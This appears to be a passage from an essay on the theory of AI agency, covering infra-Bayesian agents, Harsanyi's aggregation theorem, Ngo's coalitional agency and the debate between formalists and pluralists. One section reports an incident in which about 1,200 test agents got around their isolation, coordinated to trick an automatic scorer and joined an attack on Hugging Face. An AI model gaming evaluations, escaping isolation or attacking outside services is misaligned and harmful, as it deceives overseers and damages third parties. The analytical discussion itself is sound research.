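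*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves how fast such an agent can learn, measured by regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best policy could have guaranteed. With finitely many states and actions, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so after 100 times as many episodes, the average regret per episode is about a tenth as large. The true environment only has to stay within the limits of one of the hypotheses, and within those limits it can be as unfavorable to the agent as possible. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

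Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. When each hypothesis contained a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They then gave it two slot machines whose probability of paying 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first had paid more so far, because an adversary could have arranged those payouts to lure it away.

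The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor in the world responds to the agent's policy. A closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An open box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, but the researchers had given it the payoffs and the value of α, so it didn't have to learn anything.

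An infra-Bayesian agent has a utility function but violates independence. Suppose one bet pays 10 if a door is locked, another pays 10 if it isn't, and the agent has no idea which is true. The agent values each bet by its worst case, which is 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5 whether or not the door is locked, so the agent prefers the coin toss to either bet, although independence requires all three to be equally good. The theory is therefore a weaker version of the expected-utility model and includes ordinary expected utility as a special case.

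Aryal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this caution in another experiment, where the better of two slot machines was sometimes a trap that occasionally paid −1,000. When 99% of worlds contained the trap but a Bayesian agent initially believed only 1% did, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right starting probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent, because the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better machine even though it was harmless in almost all worlds.

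## When it is unclear which system is the agent

Theories of embedded agents put the agent inside its world, but somebody still has to decide which part of the world is the agent. Representation theorems start from a given agent's preferences and offer no way to identify that agent. This is seldom a problem with people, since a person usually has one body and one memory. It is harder with AI models, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, let them share notes, or use them as the staff of a firm.

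Suppose a company gives each of a hundred copies of a model a different test, with the instruction "pass the test". If each copy wants as many passes as possible, whoever gets them, all hundred have the same utility function and will work as a team. If each copy cares only about its own test, there are a hundred utility functions, and no copy has a reason to help another for the other's sake. An expected-utility model can represent either case, but a theorist must first decide whether to write down one set of preferences or a hundred.

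### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

A real case arose while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Most were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

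In some ways the group behaved like a single agent. One member handed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newer one later directed hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from that newer agent, directly or through others. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. They also think the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with a very long run.

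In other ways it didn't. One agent cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it already expected to pass and thought the experiment might well spoil the result. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Another agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the whole thing a "complex mini-society of AIs".

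Individual goals can explain the sacrifices, even though they look like the best evidence for a single agent. One agent that agreed to end its run reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Suppose passing is worth 1 and an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing. If ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, it would give up 0.02 and the others would gain 3 in total. It will volunteer if it cares about each of them a hundredth as much as about itself. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would have to care about each of them nearly a third as much as about itself.

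If all the agents had shared one utility function that counted every pass equally, the agent with good prospects would have volunteered too, since 3 is more than 0.9. The cancelled experiment is therefore some evidence against a shared function, if the experiment would have been useful enough. But this is only one case, and nobody measured how much the group would have gained.

### What a group can want

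Suppose that several maximisers do form a group that acts as one agent. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that comes close to determining what such a group can want. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions, which concern a fixed set of members and lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
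- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the group. If in addition some member strictly prefers p, so does the group.

Economists call the third assumption the Pareto condition. If all three hold, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions,

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where every weight is positive. The weighted sum of rewards that Skalse and Abate derived for a single agent with several objectives has the same form.

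The reason is fairly simple. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utilities, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Now mix two lotteries half and half. Each member's expected utility is then halfway between its old values, and so is the group's. A function that always preserves halfway points in this manner is linear, up to a constant that makes no difference to any choice. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but others have since repaired it.)

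*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) stresses that the weights are the same in every state and under every policy. The group can't respond to Alice doing well last week by giving Bob more weight this week. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and since a utility of 10 for one agent has no fixed relation to a utility of 10 for another, the members have to settle them some other way.

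Dropping completeness or continuity does little to avoid the theorem's conclusion. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves versions of the theorem without either axiom. In these versions, a finite group still adds up its members' utilities, although each utility may be a table of numbers rather than a single number.

Harsanyi described the theorem's philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial", according to Mongin (1994). The second assumption isn't trivial for a real group. The company board voted in circles even though each of its three members had orderly preferences. Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities, which matters more than it might seem.

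Suppose Alice and Bob each have a cake and consider a bet in which Alice gets both cakes if it rains tomorrow and Bob gets both if it doesn't. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1, so each expects to have 1.8 cakes. Both prefer to take the bet, so by the Pareto condition the group must prefer it too. But if the group gives them equal weight and counts only cakes, the total is two either way, so the group is indifferent.

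Unequal weights can fix this example, but not every example of this kind. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) states the general result that no group preferences can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto condition unless the members agree about the probability of every event. Copies of one AI model may start with the same beliefs, but they stop agreeing once they have read different things, at least until they share what they know.

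### Alice, Bob and ten cakes

In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave an example of how tightly the theorem constrains a merged agent. Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the number of cakes they get, and they want to merge into a single agent that maximises expected utility. If there are ten cakes and the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all ten. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between all the ways of dividing them, so even a slight extra consideration, such as a shorter walk to Alice's house, is enough to make it give her every cake.

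Tossing a fair coin for the cakes seems better than handing them to one person. But the merged agent can't strictly prefer the toss to both of the outright gifts, because that would violate the independence axiom. The taxi designer who wanted to give two districts a fair chance had the same problem.

The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates it with two patients who have equal claims to a single kidney. Most people would hold a lottery. According to Segal's *Randomization and fairness*, Harsanyi answered that a lottery doesn't produce an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with everything.

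Ngo's example depends heavily on each extra cake being worth as much as the last. If Alice and Bob each get utility equal to the square root of their number of cakes, giving them five each yields a total utility of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while giving all ten to one of them yields √10 ≈ 3.2. A merged agent that weights them equally then divides the cakes evenly without flipping a coin.

One reply to Ngo was that, even with the original utilities, Alice should welcome a deal that gives every cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If she is as likely as Bob to be the cheaper one, she expects half the cakes, and the saving means there are more cakes to share. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that the deal gives Alice and Bob a reason to lie about the costs beforehand, and the loser a reason to back out afterwards.

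Another reply was that Alice and Bob can toss the coin before they merge, to decide which maximiser to become. The merged agent then never has to prefer a toss to any other option. This works, but the fair step is taken by two separate agents, and the merged agent has no commitment to fairness.

### Writing fairness into the outcomes

The standard reply to Diamond, which Broome and others have defended, is that Alice getting the cakes after a fair toss is a different outcome from Alice getting them without one. Suppose any division of the ten cakes has a utility of 10, plus 1 if a fair toss decided it. The toss then has an expected utility of 11 and each gift without a toss has 10, so the group prefers the toss and satisfies all the axioms.

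However, if Alice and Bob care only about cakes, the group's preference for the first outcome violates the Pareto condition, because Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the two. Fairness can therefore matter to the group only if it already matters to Alice or Bob, and two agents that care only about cake can't build a fair agent by this method.

The axioms also require the group to rank every lottery over its outcomes. One such lottery yields "Alice wins a fair toss" with certainty, but a toss that she is certain to win isn't fair. Broome objects more generally that such theories require people to rank gambles that can't exist, such as one in which a coin determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't use such gambles, and Broome proves Harsanyi's theorem within it, but only under very strong assumptions.

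Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but object that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Also, if an observer may add a bonus for fairness whenever a group tosses a coin, the observer can make the theory fit almost anything the group does. The same problem arises with regret in Allais's example.

Bradley and Stefánsson's own solution treats a chance of getting something as a good in itself, with each extra bit of chance worth less than the one before. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to each of the two patients and half a chance of it is worth 0.6. The lottery is then worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while giving the kidney straight to one patient is worth 1, so a planner who only adds up benefits will hold the lottery. In standard expected-utility theory, though, half a chance of the kidney is worth exactly half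 as much as the kidney, so Bradley and Stefánsson have given up the standard theory for the patients as well as the planner. They also accept the awkward consequence that the best lottery may be biased if people differ in how quickly extra chances lose value.

### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo concludes that expected utility is the wrong starting point. He wants a theory of agency that is "scale-free", meaning it applies equally well to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. Expected-utility theory is very useful for analyzing conflict between agents, but it cannot represent conflict within a single agent.

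He also objects that the theory keeps beliefs and goals apart, although an agent builds both from the same concepts and both change when the concepts change, as happened with the agent that stored caloric. He adds that agents often act on habits learned by trial and error long before they have any idea why the habits work.

In Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of smaller agents in turn. The idea goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* in 1986. Ngo adds that the parts stay together by agreeing on a procedure for making decisions, which they can keep using for problems that none of them foresaw. They don't add up their utility functions, because then a member could gain by exaggerating what it wants.

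Ngo looks for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. His simplest example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she likes equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. She gets half by her own standard, he gets at least half by his, and neither has to believe anything the other says. (If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can do better by cutting unevenly, so even this procedure isn't entirely safe from strategy.)

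For a more complicated coalition, Ngo proposes a prediction market in which members bet on what will happen, an auction in which they bid for the right to carry out a plan, and a vote on what to value. In the vote, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the ballots. An observer could then treat the market prices as the coalition's beliefs and the vote's result as its goals. Ngo hypothesises that maximisers who bargained over how to decide together would often end up with something like this. He cites Andrew Critch's work on groups whose members disagree about the future. In Critch's framework, members stake their influence on their predictions, so those who predict well gain weight, whereas Harsanyi's weights never change.

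Ngo calls this idea vague and tentative, and says it needs much more mathematical structure before it counts as a meaningful theory of agency. Cole Wyeth doubts that coalitions would last, because the members could pick one of themselves at random to rule, which would turn the coalition back into an ordinary maximiser.

Ngo replies that picking a ruler at random is usually bad for everyone. If Alice and Bob have square-root utilities and ten cakes, a random ruler gives each of them an expected utility of about 1.6, while an even split gives each 2.2. But in Ngo's own cake example, each of them expects five cakes under either arrangement, so the random ruler leaves neither worse off. He also concedes that his coalitions and agents like AIXI would converge if they could plan well enough to take everything into account. He expects the difference to matter for any agent that can't, including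 many far more capable than people.

OpenAI's agents had something like a coalition's procedures. They named owners for shared files, called holds and vetoes, and eventually signed some messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. The failures that Wijk and colleagues describe came mostly from haste and confusion, and much less from members lying about what they wanted, which is the problem Ngo's procedures are meant to solve. That may be because most of the agents were copies of one model with similar aims. A coalition of agents from rival companies could behave very differently.

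### Games with many equilibria

Even when nobody tries to merge the agents, their utility functions don't determine what they will do together. In the ultimatum game, Alice proposes how to divide $10 and Bob accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose both care only about their own money and Alice must offer a whole number of dollars.

If Bob will reject anything below $4, Alice's best offer is $4. If Alice offers $4, Bob can't gain by changing his rule. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the same reasoning works for $1, $7 or any other amount, so the two utility functions are compatible with all eleven possible divisions.

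Game theorists often narrow the list by asking what Bob would do once Alice has made her offer. A dollar is better than nothing, so he should take it, and Alice should offer him $1 at most. This argument fails if Bob can commit himself in advance. If Bob is an AI agent, he might do that by letting Alice read his program, which would make a demand for $7 as credible as one for $1.

People usually use some idea of fairness to choose between equilibria. The forum post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* takes this as evidence that an agent's utility function can't contain all its values. A commenter suggests putting fairness into the function, which can help. If Bob dislikes an unfair offer enough to turn down anything under $3, and Alice knows it, she will offer $3. But the new utilities define a new game, which may also have several equilibria.

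Fairness doesn't help when the agents have the same preferences. Suppose two copies of the delivery robot meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Both get a utility of 1 if one waits while the other crosses, and 0 if they both cross or both wait. Either robot could be the one to wait, so there are two good equilibria. Both robots value these equally, so fairness gives no reason to choose one over the other.

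Expected utility tells each robot to cross if it thinks the other will wait with a probability above one half. If both think so, they meet in the middle. The theory takes that probability as an input, and it has to come from somewhere else, such as a rule that southbound robots go first. The owners, holds and vetoes on the agents' message board did the same job. (The players with reflective oracles do learn their way to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't single out which one.)

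### Drawing the boundary

All of this assumes that an observer can list the agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account in which an agent is a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, so there is no list of agents until the observer has made these four choices, which together they call a reference frame.

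When a person feels their way with a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, an AI agent built on a neural network might include the whole network or only its last few layers, and the choice of boundary can change which policy is best. Goals raise the same problem as Shah's twitching robot, since an observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so. Any principle that rules out such goals, such as simplicity, is part of the observer's frame of reference.

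Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They call the observer's choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it isn't arbitrary, because physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another. Harsanyi's theorem is a similar conversion rule for agents, relating the goals of a group to those of its members. It only works for groups that meet its conditions, and there is little reason to think that OpenAI's agents met them.

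Without a general rule, an observer can still compare frames by how well they predict behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful. In the July incident, an observer who treats each run as an agent that mainly wants to pass its own task can predict which runs will volunteer for risky experiments. Treating the whole group as one agent looking for a general way to fool the scorer better predicts what hundreds of runs will do next. The observer could also treat each model as an agent. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that two models took part and that one accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so under this frame there were two agents and one did nearly everything. A firm run by AI could be divided into agents in still more ways, and an observer might need several frames at once.

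A claim about an AI system's goals should therefore specify the system's boundary, and evidence gathered at one boundary may not apply at another. For example, some of OpenAI's agents agreed to end their own runs for the sake of an experiment, so a test of individual runs could have found them willing to shut down. Their project continued without them. The attack on Hugging Face subsided only after a large share of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why they stopped.

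## Whether one framework can be extended or several are needed

If describing one group of AI agents takes several frames, answering the safety questions about them may also take several theories. Pluralists think different questions about agents need different models, none of which replaces the others. Formalists think a single mathematical framework, perhaps an extension of expected-utility theory, can in principle handle every well-posed question about agents.

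People in AI safety have argued about something similar since 2018, when Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". Realists in this sense think reasoning is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, but no biologist can write down a formula that gives an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits. The participants don't agree on exactly what the dispute is, which is why a wiki page about it has the hedged title *Something like realism about rationality*.

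Price's equation predicts how a trait will spread once someone has measured its carriers' fitness. It takes fitness as an input, much as expected-utility theory takes utility.

### Representing any consistent choices

One formalist argument starts from how much the theory can describe:

1. Any consistent pattern of choices maximises some utility function over histories.
2. Whether an agent is safe depends on what it does and would do.
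3. So expected-utility theory can represent everything about an agent that matters for safety.

The conclusion is of little use because even the twitching robot satisfies the first premise. Some utility functions are also impractical to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of a person who could prefer road networks that let a salesman visit every town within a certain total distance. Checking whether a large network qualifies may take far too long.

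A formalist can reply that a framework provides a language and the laws come later. *My research agenda in agent foundations* expresses hope for a mathematical definition of an agent that would do for AI what Newton's *Principia* did for moving objects and the Church–Turing thesis did for computing. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, also fits any motion, because a physicist can always suppose a force that would produce it. It makes predictions only when combined with laws about particular forces, such as gravity. For agents, the missing laws would describe which goals a given kind of training produces, and research on that has barely started.

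The comparison with computing is less encouraging. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a very simple imaginary machine can compute anything a person can compute by following rules. Programmers still use many languages, and no one can predict what a program will do just from knowing that the simple machine could run it.

### A single scale for trade-offs

A second argument is about what agents need:

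1. Capable agents often have to give up some of one thing they value to get more of another.
2. An agent whose trade-offs don't fit a single scale will sometimes make a series of choices that leaves it with less of everything.
3. So capable agents will tend to have a single scale, and a theory of them can assume one.

The hospital administrator's budget supports the second premise when someone makes many small choices, but not when they face a large choice only once. *Beyond Preferences* describes someone who can either stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no exchange rate between security and freedom, and none of her other choices has to expose her to a loss.

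The paper accepts a single scale in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality for price or time for comfort, but it objects to extending the scale across settings. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 9 when its user asks for something easy and 4 when the user asks for something hard, and it maximises the total. It then has a reason to talk the user into asking for easy things, if doing so reduces its reward by less than 5.

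*Beyond Preferences* suggests that an assistant should instead have preferences only between futures in which the user gives the same instructions at the same times. It would then do each job as well as it could, but would gain nothing by influencing which jobs it got. The idea extends Thornley's proposal about lives of different lengths. According to the paper, nobody knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

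An assistant with two jobs still has to divide its time between them, as a formalist might object. The proposal allows for this, because the assistant has a complete ranking of the futures in which the user asks for both jobs. An agent therefore needs a common scale for whatever it regularly trades off, which may be much less than everything it deals with.

### The record of repairs

Formalists can also point to their record:

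1. Critics have found many things that the standard models can't express.
2. Theorists have answered most of these criticisms with a formal repair.
3. So the gaps that remain are probably temporary.

The repairs include rewards that depend on past events, ranked lists of utilities for absolute priorities, and reflective oracles for agents that predict one another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is broader in scope. It describes a hypothetical protocol for an AI system that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. The protocol is built on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that Vanessa Kosoy also offers as a treatment of changing concepts. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo explains the reason for using such difficult mathematics. Anyone can discuss whether wanting things naturally leads to seeking power because the discussion is vague, but that vagueness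 also makes the question intractable.

Critics can answer that many of the repairs give up an axiom of expected utility, so the record is better evidence for mathematical methods in general than for expected utility. Other repairs leave the hardest part unsolved. For example, some designs for agents that accept shutdown need a definition of honesty or of an authorised request but don't supply one.

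Even if the first complaint is right, one framework may be enough. Geometers gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and arrived at a more general theory that includes his as a special case. If the theory of agents developed similarly, formalists would be right that there is one framework, even if it was no longer expected utility.

### Active inference as the wider theory

Active inference models an agent as a predictor that acts to bring about what it prefers to observe. Some of its supporters claim that it already provides the wider theory, with expected utility as a special case. Kuhn (2025) tests this claim in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*.

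In the simplest version, the agent can see the state of the world, and it prefers some states s to others according to a probability distribution g(s). It chooses the action with the highest value of

E[ln g(s)] + H,

where H is the entropy of the resulting state, a measure of how unpredictable that state is. Supporters often make g(s) proportional to e raised to the power of the reward in s. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the agent then maximises expected reward plus entropy.

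Kuhn's example is a paraglider choosing between a 1 km mountain, whose top she reaches with probability 0.6, and a 1.5 km mountain, whose top she reaches with probability 0.4. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, which is worth 0. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 km and an entropy of 0.67, so an active-inference agent with height as its reward is indifferent. An expected-utility maximiser might prefer one, depending on how her utility varies with height. If her utility is the square root of the height, the first mountain is worth 0.6 and the second 0.4 × √1.5 ≈ 0.49, so she climbs the first. If it is the square of the height, the first is still worth 0.6 but the second is worth 0.9, so she climbs the second.

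The active-inference agent could copy her if g were based on her utilities instead of the heights. Kuhn doubts that this fits the philosophy behind active inference, which is meant to derive behaviour from physics without appealing to subjective tastes.

Even then, the entropy term would affect the agent's choices. Suppose one action certainly leads to a state with a utility of 1, while another leads to one of two states with equal probability, each with a utility of 0.5. The first action scores 1, and the second scores 0.5 plus an entropy of 0.69, or 1.19. The agent takes the gamble, although it prefers the certain outcome to either possible result of the gamble. If every utility is doubled, the scores are 2 and 1.69, and the agent chooses the certain outcome. An expected-utility maximiser would never take the gamble, and doubling its utilities would never change its choice. As the utilities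 get larger, the entropy matters less, so expected utility is still a limiting case.

Supporters of the newer framework have also underestimated expected-utility theory. In one of their examples, an agent in a T-shaped maze gets 1 for entering the correct arm and −1 for entering the wrong one, and cannot turn back. It can first look at a cue that shows which arm is correct. An expected-utility maximiser that compares whole plans will look, because guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and looking first is worth 1. The supporters had reported that an expected-utility agent has no interest in the cue.

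Kuhn then works in the other direction, adding a limit on deliberation to expected utility. The resulting agent makes the same choices as an active-inference agent if their preference distributions match and both can see the state of the world. When they can't see the state, the formulas differ by one term, which measures how unpredictable the observations would be to someone who knew it. Only the limited maximiser's formula rewards this unpredictability. Each theory can therefore reproduce the other under certain conditions, but neither makes the other redundant.

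### Different verdicts on the same system

The formalists' most practical argument concerns decisions:

1. A developer has to decide whether to release a system.
2. Different models can give different verdicts on the same system.
3. Pluralists have no rule for resolving these conflicts.
4. So pluralism can't tell the developer whether the system is safe.

Suppose AI agents run an entire firm. The firm looks aligned to an economist, because it follows the regulations, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders, and to a decision theorist, because its agents pursue exactly the goals that their designers wrote down. But it looks misaligned to a researcher who studies cooperation, because it is drawing its rivals into a dangerous race, and to a biologist, because its agents are so alike that a single shock could destroy the firm, as one disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

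A sceptic can reply that the firm will do the same things however people describe it. On this view, calling it a market or an organism is neither true nor false, and at best suggests questions worth asking. A defender can answer that the descriptions lead to different predictions, which people can check.

These four findings are compatible, however. A firm can obey the law, pursue its stated goals, worsen a race and be fragile at the same time. The apparent conflict comes from using "aligned" to mean several different things, which a single mathematical framework wouldn't prevent.

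A pluralist could adopt the rule that developers should release a system only if no model reveals a serious danger. Builders follow a similar rule, since a good fire inspection doesn't make up for weak foundations. But each added model can also lead developers to reject more safe systems. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of safe systems, about 40% of safe systems will fail at least one. Someone then has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one real danger. Expected utility is well suited to that decision, but only after developers have used the other models to identify the dangers.

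Models can also make incompatible predictions, for example if one predicts that the firm will stop a project on request and another predicts that it won't. Formalists have the same difficulty, because two utility functions can fit everything an agent has done so far and still predict different actions next. Both sides need more evidence about the firm to resolve such conflicts.

### What a tractable model leaves out

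Pluralists have a general argument about models:

1. A model is useful because it leaves most things out.
2. Expected-utility models leave out how goals arise and where an agent's boundary lies, among other things.
3. Some safety questions are about exactly these things.
4. A model that put everything back would be as hard to understand as the system itself.
5. So different questions need different models.

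Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model each tube of the mould with a feedback rule:

rate of change of ρᵢ = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in tube i, ρᵢ* is its target, and the sum runs over the neighbouring tubes. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A tube with a density of 0.4, a target of 0.6 and one neighbour at 0.8 then grows denser at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14. The model contains no memory, map or utilities. It predicts that the mould will recover quickly from familiar disturbances and won't learn from one trial to the next.

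Other fields model the same organism differently. Developmental biologists treat its regions as small agents that coordinate, which better captures how it responds to new disturbances. Computer scientists treat it as an algorithm and estimate how its solution time grows with the size of the maze. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent. Hallgren concludes that none of these approaches is simply wrong, because each makes predictions that hold in some contexts.

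Hallgren compares this to physicists' choice between thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure, and kinetic theory, which describes its molecules. Physicists can derive much of thermodynamics from the statistics of molecules, so they know when each theory applies. Formalists will like the comparison for that reason, but the derivation starts from a theory of the parts. Engineers already have a complete theory of an AI system's parts, the arithmetic its network performs, and they can't tell the system's goals from it. Expected utility describes the preferences of the whole system, so using it to unite the models would be like deriving the molecules from the temperature.

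### One intelligence or many

Researchers disagree in a similar way about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who regard intelligence as a single capacity measurable in principle in any system, from pluralists, who see many capacities with no common measure. Its main example of realism is Hutter's work on AIXI.

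Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. This method would work badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist says that only the human observer sees a planning problem, and that the ants are just doing what worked for their ancestors.

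The two views lead to different approaches to safety. Realists tend to worry about a superintelligent agent that can pursue its goals in every domain, and look for a general method of alignment. Pluralists tend to worry about particular harms in areas like medicine or criminal justice, and want separate tests and rules for each.

If pluralism about intelligence means that any strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who rejects common measures will find it hard to judge whether a new system is dangerous. They suggest asking about relations instead, such as how dangerous the system is to certain other agents. That question is closer to what a regulator needs to know, and it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

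Researchers can also combine the two views. Someone might believe that a universal process underlies all intelligence but use separate tests for each domain because nobody has a good universal test. A formalist about agents can likewise use several frameworks in practice.

### Repairs that may not combine

The formalists' record of repairs also provides an argument for the other side:

1. Different repairs drop different axioms. Absolute priorities violate continuity, gaps in preferences violate completeness, and preparing for the worst case violates independence.
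2. A real AI system may need several of these repairs.
3. The guarantees that come with one repair may depend on an axiom that another drops.
4. So the repairs may not add up to one useful framework.

For example, suppose the delivery robot gives absolute priority to avoiding injury and also prepares for the worst case. It must go through one of two gates. A person is standing behind one of them and will be injured if the robot uses it, but the robot has no idea which gate that is. Each gate has a worst-case injury probability of 1. If the robot tosses a coin, the probability is 1/2 wherever the person is standing, so tossing a coin is better than choosing either gate. An agent with absolute priorities that satisfies independence never needs to choose at random in a finite environment with discounting. Preparing for the worst case removes independence, so this guarantee no longer holds.

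Some repairs can be combined, since versions of Harsanyi's theorem about groups hold without either completeness or continuity. A common framework can also always be made by keeping only the axioms that all the repairs share, and it includes each repair as a special case. But if the repairs between them drop continuity, completeness and independence, the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms left is transitivity, which excludes circular preferences and not much else. Geometry remained useful without Euclid's axiom about parallels because much of its structure was left. For a theory of agents to remain similarly useful, theorists would have to find new assumptions to replace the ones they gave up.

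### What a dominant framework hides

The last pluralist argument is about researchers instead of agents:

1. Most research on alignment relies on utility maximisation.
2. Researchers mostly study problems that they can state with the tools they have.
3. So problems that utility maximisation can't state get too little attention.

The best evidence for the first premise is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a survey published in August 2026. The researchers started from four highly cited papers, mostly about training AI systems with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two researchers read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it. They judged that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, as part of their technical approach. They also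 found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

The readers agreed about utility maximisation 84.2% of the time, but two people who each said "yes" at random to 87% of the papers would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.365.

The sample matters more, because it consists of papers that cite the founding work on training with human feedback. This method usually involves fitting a reward function to people's judgements and then maximising it, so these papers are very likely to use utility maximisation. The survey calls the result unsurprising for this reason. The figure shows how common the approach is in one large branch of alignment research, but not in the whole field or whether these researchers think of AI systems as ideal expected-utility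 maximisers.

*Beyond Preferences* gives an example for the second premise. When a trained system pursues the wrong goal, researchers typically describe the problem as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one its designers intended. Matching the functions more closely, the obvious solution, may be the wrong thing to work on if the system has no stable utility function or the designers don't have one in mind.

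But a precise framework can also help researchers find its gaps. They discovered how hard it is to make an agent accept shutdown by trying to write a suitable utility function and proving that their attempts failed. With a looser theory, they might have missed the difficulty. The argument from neglect is therefore a good reason to fund other approaches alongside expected-utility models, but not to abandon them.

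### Norms for social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than asking for variety. It rejects four theses that it finds throughout alignment research:

- People act, at least approximately, to satisfy preferences that a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
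- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

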